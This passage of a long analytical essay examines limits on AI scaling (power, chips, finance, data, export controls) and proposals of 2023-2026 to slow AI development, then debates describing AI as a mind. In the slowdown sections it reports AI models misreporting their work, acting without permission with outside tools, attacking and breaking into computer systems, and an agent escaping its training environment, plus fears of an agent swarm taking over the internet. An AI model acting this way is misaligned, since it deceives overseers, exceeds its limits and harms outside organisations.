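| g = 4, e = 1.4, runs 20% longer each year | 2.4× | Early 2029 |
| Past trend in power continues | 2.2× | Mid-2029 |

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will need all of the largest planned site at about the time it opens, or even before. The formula seems sound. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Computing capacity has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.4, the same as the efficiency gain.

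Training runs could keep growing even if they outgrew a single site, because companies can train a model at several sites at once. Google DeepMind has already done so, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt (GW) run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take more than 5 GW. It later forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would use 4 to 16 GW, though it doubts that the upper end is feasible.

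Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the immediate shortage is of grid connections. Companies get round it by generating their own power on site, usually from gas. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. Electricity also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. Ostrovsky therefore thinks that American supply will probably keep up, even if data centres demand 100 GW by 2030, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of American industry used in 2025.

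A Stanford course page presents the opposite view. According to the page, computing can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which is energy capacity, growing by 15% a year compared with 45% for chip production. But AI uses only a few per cent of American electricity, so for some years it can grow much faster than the total supply by taking a larger share, leaving less for other users if necessary.

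### Chips and memory

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The shortage also affects customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep pace with demand, so paying users ran into usage limits and outages.

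Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold. If training runs stay the same length, the largest run's share of new chips has to double every year, so a share of 2% would reach 100% in under six years. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, the largest run would not need all of Fairwater until late 2030.

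Chips are still improving, contrary to what Dettmers expected. Their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so pessimism was reasonable in early 2024. Calculating speed also understates some of the progress, because AI agents depend heavily on how fast chips can move data as well. In the year to November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6 times, but the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

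Moving data quickly requires high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Memory is now scarce enough to affect companies outside the AI race. TweakTown lists memory supply and rising component costs among the reasons to expect lower sales and smaller margins at Apple.

### Finance

The amount of new computing power companies can buy depends on their spending and on performance per dollar. The four companies' spending grew by a factor of 1.8 in 2026, and performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Multiplied together, these give 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI measures. If spending stopped growing, the amount of new computing power bought would still increase by about half each year.

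The four companies' spending cannot keep growing by a factor of 1.8 a year until 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger. At that rate, they would spend $7.8 trillion in 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) equated $670 billion with about 2% of American GDP, so $7.8 trillion would be nearly a quarter of today's American economy.

Lenders have not yet stopped funding the expansion of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of data-centre investment in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion of this is for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion is for data centres at five sites.

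Most of this lending depends on guarantees from companies that profit from the project. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the bulk of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The guaranteed lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the difference. Google gives similar support to the data-centre loans. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

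In its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information described capital rather than computing power as the main bottleneck. Both assessments could be right, because borrowers without a rich guarantor find it harder to raise money. The guarantees also concentrate the risk. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom and Google would have to pay out just as their own sales were falling. For now the lenders are betting that revenue will grow, and the bet is partly self-fulfilling because their money builds the capacity that would allow that growth.

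### Training data

The timing of a data shortage is the hardest to predict. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and models are still improving.

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This lets them use computing power to generate training data, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It helps much less with work that takes months to judge, such as running a hospital department. A shortage of data could therefore hold back some abilities that AGI requires long after it has stopped limiting others.

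### Export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (from 2022), while Nvidia's would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

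High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese manufacturers in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The effect is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

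| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Power for computing hardware | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Capacity per MW | 476 | 1,184 |

These figures, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and its page on the largest sites, put Horinger nearer to 5.5%. Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's power but gets only 40% as much computing from each megawatt, which suggests that chips limit it more than electricity does. The gap will probably widen, since Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in the United States should have 3.7 million.

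A change in US export policy could ease this constraint quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Any forecast of when a Chinese company will build AGI therefore depends on assumptions about US export policy.

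### Permits and local opposition

Inside the United States, much of the resistance is local. When xAI installed gas turbines for its first Memphis data centre, reportedly without pollution controls, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Data centres' effect on electricity bills is less clear. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

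Some places have responded by temporarily banning new data centres. According to a Heatmap headline listed by Faster, Please!, opponents have challenged these bans in court as unconstitutional. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. It said it would look for another site in the area, and it kept building Fairwater in the same county.

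Local refusals like the one in Caledonia delay a company, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but they have little effect on total construction while other places are willing to host data centres. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, 15 of them in Texas alone. A national ban, or similar bans in many states at once, would reduce construction more.

### Falling costs

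Anyone who argues that resources will run out also has to account for how quickly developers are learning to get the same results with fewer resources. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two.

The rate varies widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 24.5-fold a year for the MATH 500 set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold for the harder AIME 2024. Epoch AI has given a range of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. These figures all describe scores that some model has already reached. They are little help in predicting the cost of reaching a new one, and the cost of training frontier models is still rising 3.5-fold a year.

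Cheaper results have not reduced the demand for chips and power either because, as Ostrovsky points out, larger models and more customers have more than used up the savings. The savings also depend on the build-out, since finding better methods takes many experiments, which need chips too. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates, including OpenAI, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing power for research and development. A chip shortage would therefore slow the search for more efficient methods.

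### How far a shortage would move the date

A simple calculation shows how these limits could affect a forecast. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to additional computing power and half to better algorithms. Suppose each contributes a factor of 5 a year, and AGI requires a thousandfold increase in the two combined. The thousandfold figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithms | Years until AGI |
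|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5× | 2.1 |
| 2.5× | 5× | 2.7 |
| None | 5× | 4.3 |
| None | 2.5× | 7.5 |

Limiting the growth of training compute to the rate of chip sales delays AGI by about seven months. Freezing training compute doubles the wait, or more than triples it if algorithmic research slows as well. These delays are long enough to make a forecast of a specific year wrong, so any such forecast depends on lenders, chipmakers and governments continuing to cooperate, although AGI still arrives in every scenario.

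To show that AGI is impossible, a critic would need to know that it requires more resources than anyone could ever assemble. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not require gigawatts, although current methods of building it may. Dettmers could still be right that developers using current methods will run out of affordable hardware before they produce AGI. AGI would then require a better method, and shortages of chips and power are not evidence of whether anyone will find one.

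Plentiful resources would not make AGI inevitable either. If it depends on an ability that more computing power does not bring, such as learning continuously from experience, companies could build everything they have ordered and still not achieve it. They would still owe much of the money. Meta will owe rent on some of its data centres for up to 30 years, and power companies are basing their plans on the expected demand. These commitments create momentum in Hughes's sense, and each new lease adds to it.

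## Whether AI development can be slowed: the proposals of 2023 to 2026

Leases and loans give each AI company a reason to keep building, but people who call AI unstoppable usually point to competition instead. If one company or country holds back, they argue, another will overtake it. This is the best argument for inevitability because it depends only on rivals not wanting to lose, rather than on technology following a logic of its own.

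### How rivalry spreads technology

Allan Dafoe worked out a general version of this argument in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. Some technologies make a society much richer or much stronger in war. If a society refuses such a technology, for whatever reason, neighbours that adopt it can conquer that society, take over its trade or frighten it into copying them. Eventually most surviving societies have the technology, even if few people in any of them wanted it.

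Japan, for example, could do without modern guns as long as nobody was in a position to exploit their absence. Its gunsmiths made muskets in large numbers in the sixteenth century, but after the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars and kept most foreigners out, gun-making dwindled and hardly advanced for two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and a little over fifty years later an industrialised Japan defeated Russia in a modern war.

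The mechanism therefore works only if the technology gives a large advantage, rivals are near enough to use it, those who wait cannot easily catch up later, and no agreement or dominant power holds everyone back together. This kind of selection also takes time. War and trade eliminate societies over decades, so a company that waits two months will not necessarily fail.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, support part of this account. They argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. But states mostly adopt technology already invented abroad, so competition better explains why countries would copy a working AGI than why anyone has to build the first one. Dafoe also treats the outcome as unsettled, since he describes his work as a search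 for "levers for avoiding the risks".

### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people have it in mind when they say that someone else will build AGI if they don't.

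The table leaves out danger. Suppose that racing might cause a disaster that hurts both companies, whoever is responsible. Let *d* be the expected loss, meaning the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to each company. Every outcome in which at least one company races is then worse by *d*. If *d* is 6, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
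| A races | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B races, A faces the disaster anyway and does better by racing. Each company's best choice is to do what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, in which both race or neither does. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes this kind of game, called an assurance game, once *d* exceeds 4.

In an assurance game A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let *q* be the probability that B holds back. A's expected payoffs are

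Hold back: 6*q* − *d*(1 − *q*)

Race: (10 − *d*)*q* + (4 − *d*)(1 − *q*) = 6*q* + 4 − *d*

Holding back is better when *qd* > 4. If *d* is 6, A has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back, but if *d* is 40, a 10% chance is enough. Talk of inevitability can therefore be self-fulfilling. If *d* is 6 and such talk lowers A's trust in B from 70% to 60%, A will race. A bank run, Jedlička's example of a self-fulfilling belief, has the same structure, because customers withdraw their money when they expect others to.

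Inspection can replace some of this trust. Suppose each company has a probability *v* of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. Racing against a company that holds back is then worth only 10 − 6*v* − *d*, so holding back is the better choice when *d* + 6*v* > 4. Even if nobody believes in the danger (*d* = 0), inspection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided that it catches more than two cheats in three. If *d* is 6, a 50% chance of catching a cheat reduces the trust A needs from 67% to 29%.

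The size of the prize also matters. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. Someone who believes this might replace the 10 with a 20, and without inspection *d* would have to exceed 14 before holding back made sense. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think a lead of a few months means little, might replace the 10 with a 7, and *d* would have to exceed only 1. Treating AGI as a finishing line therefore makes restraint look less reasonable, whether or not there is such a line.

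Real races have more than two participants. If A has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five comply is only 59%, assuming they decide independently. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If A's own racing added more than 4 to its expected loss, A should hold back whatever B did.

At least one company has described its own position as an assurance game. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI developer as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This commits the company to nothing until its rivals act, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to say it sincerely, because it would gain by continuing while its rivals paused.

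### From the pause letter to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but it was not binding and no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

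Two months after the letter, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* why they thought stopping was unrealistic. They wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and that preventing it might take a global surveillance regime. This is among the clearest statements of technological determinism that any AI company has published. Yet they thought people could influence the pace of development, and in the same post they suggested that governments could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

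In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. These conditions replaced the fixed pause in training that the 2023 letter had asked for, but the statement had no more legal force than the letter, and no company stopped work because of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a possible binding version, which no government has adopted. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research, while people kept access to current AI applications. Verification is central to the draft because the two countries don't trust each other.

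The heads of AI companies began to call for a slowdown themselves in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said he had changed his mind because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet.

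In terms of the game, Amodei's estimate of *d* had risen, and he had come to believe that extra time would reduce it. His plan begins with each company giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that others could verify that it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised within a day to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

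The commitment on evaluators has had results. In October Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. But evaluators inside a company can only report how fast it is developing AI. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still believes the premise of the race argument, that if his side did not build AI, it might leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has made the same case at greater length, arguing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

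Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race and insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A coordinated slowdown may suit whoever is ahead, and Amodei promises one "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason for somebody else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is right.

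Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and the American government was one of them. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. The same day, he ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. If officials use the term for every AI system, it will be hard to write a rule that applies only to superintelligence.

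### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reports in a Wall Street Journal story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

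No law or agreement required OpenAI to shelve the model. If racing were always in a company's interest, OpenAI should have released it. But the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation with customers as much as it was protecting the public. Basu notes that the day after the announcement, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

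The shelving also did little to slow OpenAI down. The company said it would turn to future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, although in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI thus seems to have used some of the delay to make the model safer, as intended.

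OpenAI went further the same month. After an agent escaped from its closed training environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence than the shelved model that a leading company can stop on its own, because pausing training delays the research itself, whereas a company can still learn from a finished model it shelves. The pause had evidently ended by that autumn, when OpenAI launched a new flagship model.

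### Limits on how capable AI may become

Because stopping alone was expensive, Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that OpenAI and its rivals adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had doubted that anyone could prevent superintelligence from being built.

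The proposal is not yet binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply. It does include a way of measuring capability. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this method a week earlier.

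Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. The text is divided into *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gave a probability of *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a capability limit would be a score that companies promise not to go below.

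Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but sees two problems. One is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one company divides it into 500 tokens and the other into 400. The average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, so the perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Scoring models per character would correct for this, but not for differences in training data.

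The other problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI's models had learned to reason step by step before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but would have allowed nearly all the other progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.2, so a limit adopted now would restrict companies more.

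Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not cover. Both companies have nevertheless disclosed figures they would normally hide from each other, a small gain in verification.

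Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer than perplexity to what worries Amodei, but they are also harder for an outsider to check. Embedded evaluators could help with that.

OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently already failed to complete a simpler arrangement, a deal to test each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that they reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that liability would make such deals unstable. If a rival documents a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence against the company in court. A company can avoid that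 risk by refusing outside tests, unless the law requires every company to accept them.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to slow AI development would do that. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement.

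The plaintiffs would normally have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements by several executives are not necessarily an agreement. The suit has not forced any company to speed up, but it makes it riskier for rivals to talk, which they need to do in an assurance game to trust each other. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages cooperation on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. Companies in Europe cannot apply for a waiver, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

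Governments could solve this problem without exempting companies from antitrust law. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about it in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a law imposed the same limit on every company, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

### State laws and the Manchester Compact

Three American states have passed laws that bind the leading developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements.

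| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

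These laws require companies to disclose information and, in Illinois, to let outsiders check it, but they do not limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it covers. California's law had been in force for eight months when Amodei wrote that progress had accelerated drastically. The laws may still help a later slowdown, since companies and governments cannot enforce a limit without knowing what is happening inside the laboratories.

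Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, the day of Altman and Brockman's proposal, his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now the plan binds neither other countries nor companies in Britain. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a sensible place to attempt the last step of Amodei's plan.

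Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further than any of these laws. Microsoft objects to a race with "no clear finish line" and no rules, and wants governments to test the most advanced models before release. It also wants graduated limits on research that AI conducts by itself, and legislation that would let governments restrict access to computing power if necessary. Such legislation could directly change the pace of AI development. Microsoft would bear some of the cost, but mandatory testing also favours large companies that can afford it.

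### Cloning and nuclear power

People have held back powerful technologies before. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since. Technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle, because Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. The United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding, so the restraint does not depend on a binding worldwide ban.

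Human cloning is a poor guide to AI because it offers very little competitive advantage. A country that cloned its best general would have to raise the clone from infancy. Dafoe's mechanism therefore hardly applies, and revulsion was enough to stop the research. But AI companies already earn billions from their models, and armed forces use those models.

Nuclear power is a harder test because it has obvious economic value. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but voted in a 1978 referendum, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut down its last three in 2023. In each case voters or governments gave up a working technology after companies had spent large sums on it, so momentum in Hughes's sense did not make the outcome inevitable.

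These countries could refuse nuclear power because they had substitutes. They burned coal and gas, built wind farms and bought electricity from neighbours, some of it from French reactors. Their decisions also did not stop other countries from building reactors, as China continued to do. A country could similarly refuse to host AI developers and still buy AI services from abroad, but this would do little to delay AGI. Stopping AGI would require restraint from every country able to build it, including those that expect a military advantage from it.

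Like nuclear power stations, AI data centres are large and hard to hide, so inspectors could plausibly count chips and measure electricity use. Inspectors could not so easily detect a better training method, which might let a developer make the same progress with fewer chips.

### What a short delay can prove

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved one model, paused work on others and went on competing. This refuted the claim that "AI is unstoppable", if the claim means that no company can hold back a model its rivals would release and still compete. One would also expect this outcome from Dafoe's mechanism, because under competition a company loses much more by staying behind for a long time than by delaying briefly.

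A delay of a few weeks hardly tests the claim that AGI will arrive whatever people do, because that claim is about a much longer period. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two". No delay on record between 2023 and 2026 comes close to that. Some measures were binding on companies, but none of these limited how fast they developed AI, and the proposals that would have done so were not binding. People who regard the arrival of AGI as settled can fairly point out that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within two months of the decision to shelve its predecessor.

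But this record does not show that a longer slowdown is impossible, because no government has yet tried to impose one. Amodei and Altman have both asked for common rules, and the difficulty of writing a plausible long slowdown for AI 2027 predates both requests. Their requests may be partly self-serving, and neither man has accepted a limit that would stop the next model. Still, companies that ask for a rule binding all of them are behaving more like players in an assurance game than in a race that nobody can leave. Whether they support a specific limit once a government proposes one will make it clearer which game they are in.

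## Describing AI as a mind: whether human comparisons should be dropped

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the press described the model as less honest than its predecessors and readier to act without permission. People normally use such words about each other, and some critics of AGI think nobody should use them about software. Their objection covers three habits. The first is using people as a yardstick, as in "human-level AI". The second is giving a system a human role, as Amodei did with his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did in 2024 when he predicted AI that would resemble a "drop-in remote worker". The third is using mental words, such as "knows", "lies" and "wants", to explain what a system does.

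Someone can accept one of these habits and reject the others. A chess player may say a program is stronger than any human without thinking that it wants to win. An engineer may say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without expecting it to do a caretaker's job.

### Models as libraries and markets

The best-developed alternative to treating AI as a mind is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. It argues that people should compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies instead of with intelligent agents.

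A cultural technology, such as a library or an internet search engine, lets people use information that others have gathered. A social technology coordinates people by condensing what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek's example was the price of a good, from which buyers can learn how scarce it is without knowing why. The price is useful partly because it leaves out nearly everything about how the good is made. Farrell and colleagues think that a language model similarly condenses a vast body of text. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

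This comparison raises questions that discussions of AGI tend to omit. Models are most accurate about situations common in their training data, so they might make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. Writers and publishers have always needed each other while disagreeing about money, and AI companies now have the same conflict with the people whose work they train on. Earlier technologies of this kind became safer only because people built institutions around them, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. These issues matter whether or not a model is intelligent, and they leave plenty of room for political choice.

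The claim that models are not agents has held up less well. According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates and design new goals. In March 2025 they thought all AI systems were very far from this and that scaling up large models would not change it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could master nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, at least with the adapted setup. Mastering these games involves acting and revising models of the world, though in small worlds with fixed rules, and it is much weaker evidence of designing new goals. Developers had changed their training methods as well as their scale, so the prediction about scaling alone was never fully tested.

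Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that anyone who expects these models to grow into "self-motivated agents" has put them in the wrong category. The word "self-motivated" makes the claim easier to defend, because a system can pursue a goal that somebody else gave it without being self-motivated. But something can be both a social technology and an agent. A company condenses the knowledge of its staff, and it also signs contracts and tries to outdo its rivals. An AI agent with the right password can log in to a hospital's network, which a library cannot do, so predicting what the agent will do there requires more than the comparison with libraries.

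### Whether the comparison demeans people

The linguist Emily Bender objects to human comparisons on moral grounds. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, Bender (2024) argues that the metaphor of the brain as a computer makes calculation look like the core of human thought, so people give less weight to emotion, relationships and practical judgement. The metaphor also works in reverse, when people think of a computer as a kind of brain and credit it with too much understanding.

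In one of Bender's examples, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compared language models with Deafblind people in 2021. He cited Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts, so that a model with no senses might form them too. Bender replies that Agüera y Arcas could not show that a model has an inner life, and so ended up likening disabled people to something plainly not human. The argument is also weak. Keller's case shows that a mind can form concepts without sight and hearing, but she still had touch, smell and a teacher, whereas a language model has only text.

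Bender's claim is partly moral and partly causal. It is wrong to treat disabled people as props in an argument about software, however capable the software becomes. The claim that saying "the model understands" generally makes people think less of each other is empirical, and Bender supports it with examples of disrespect rather than measurements.

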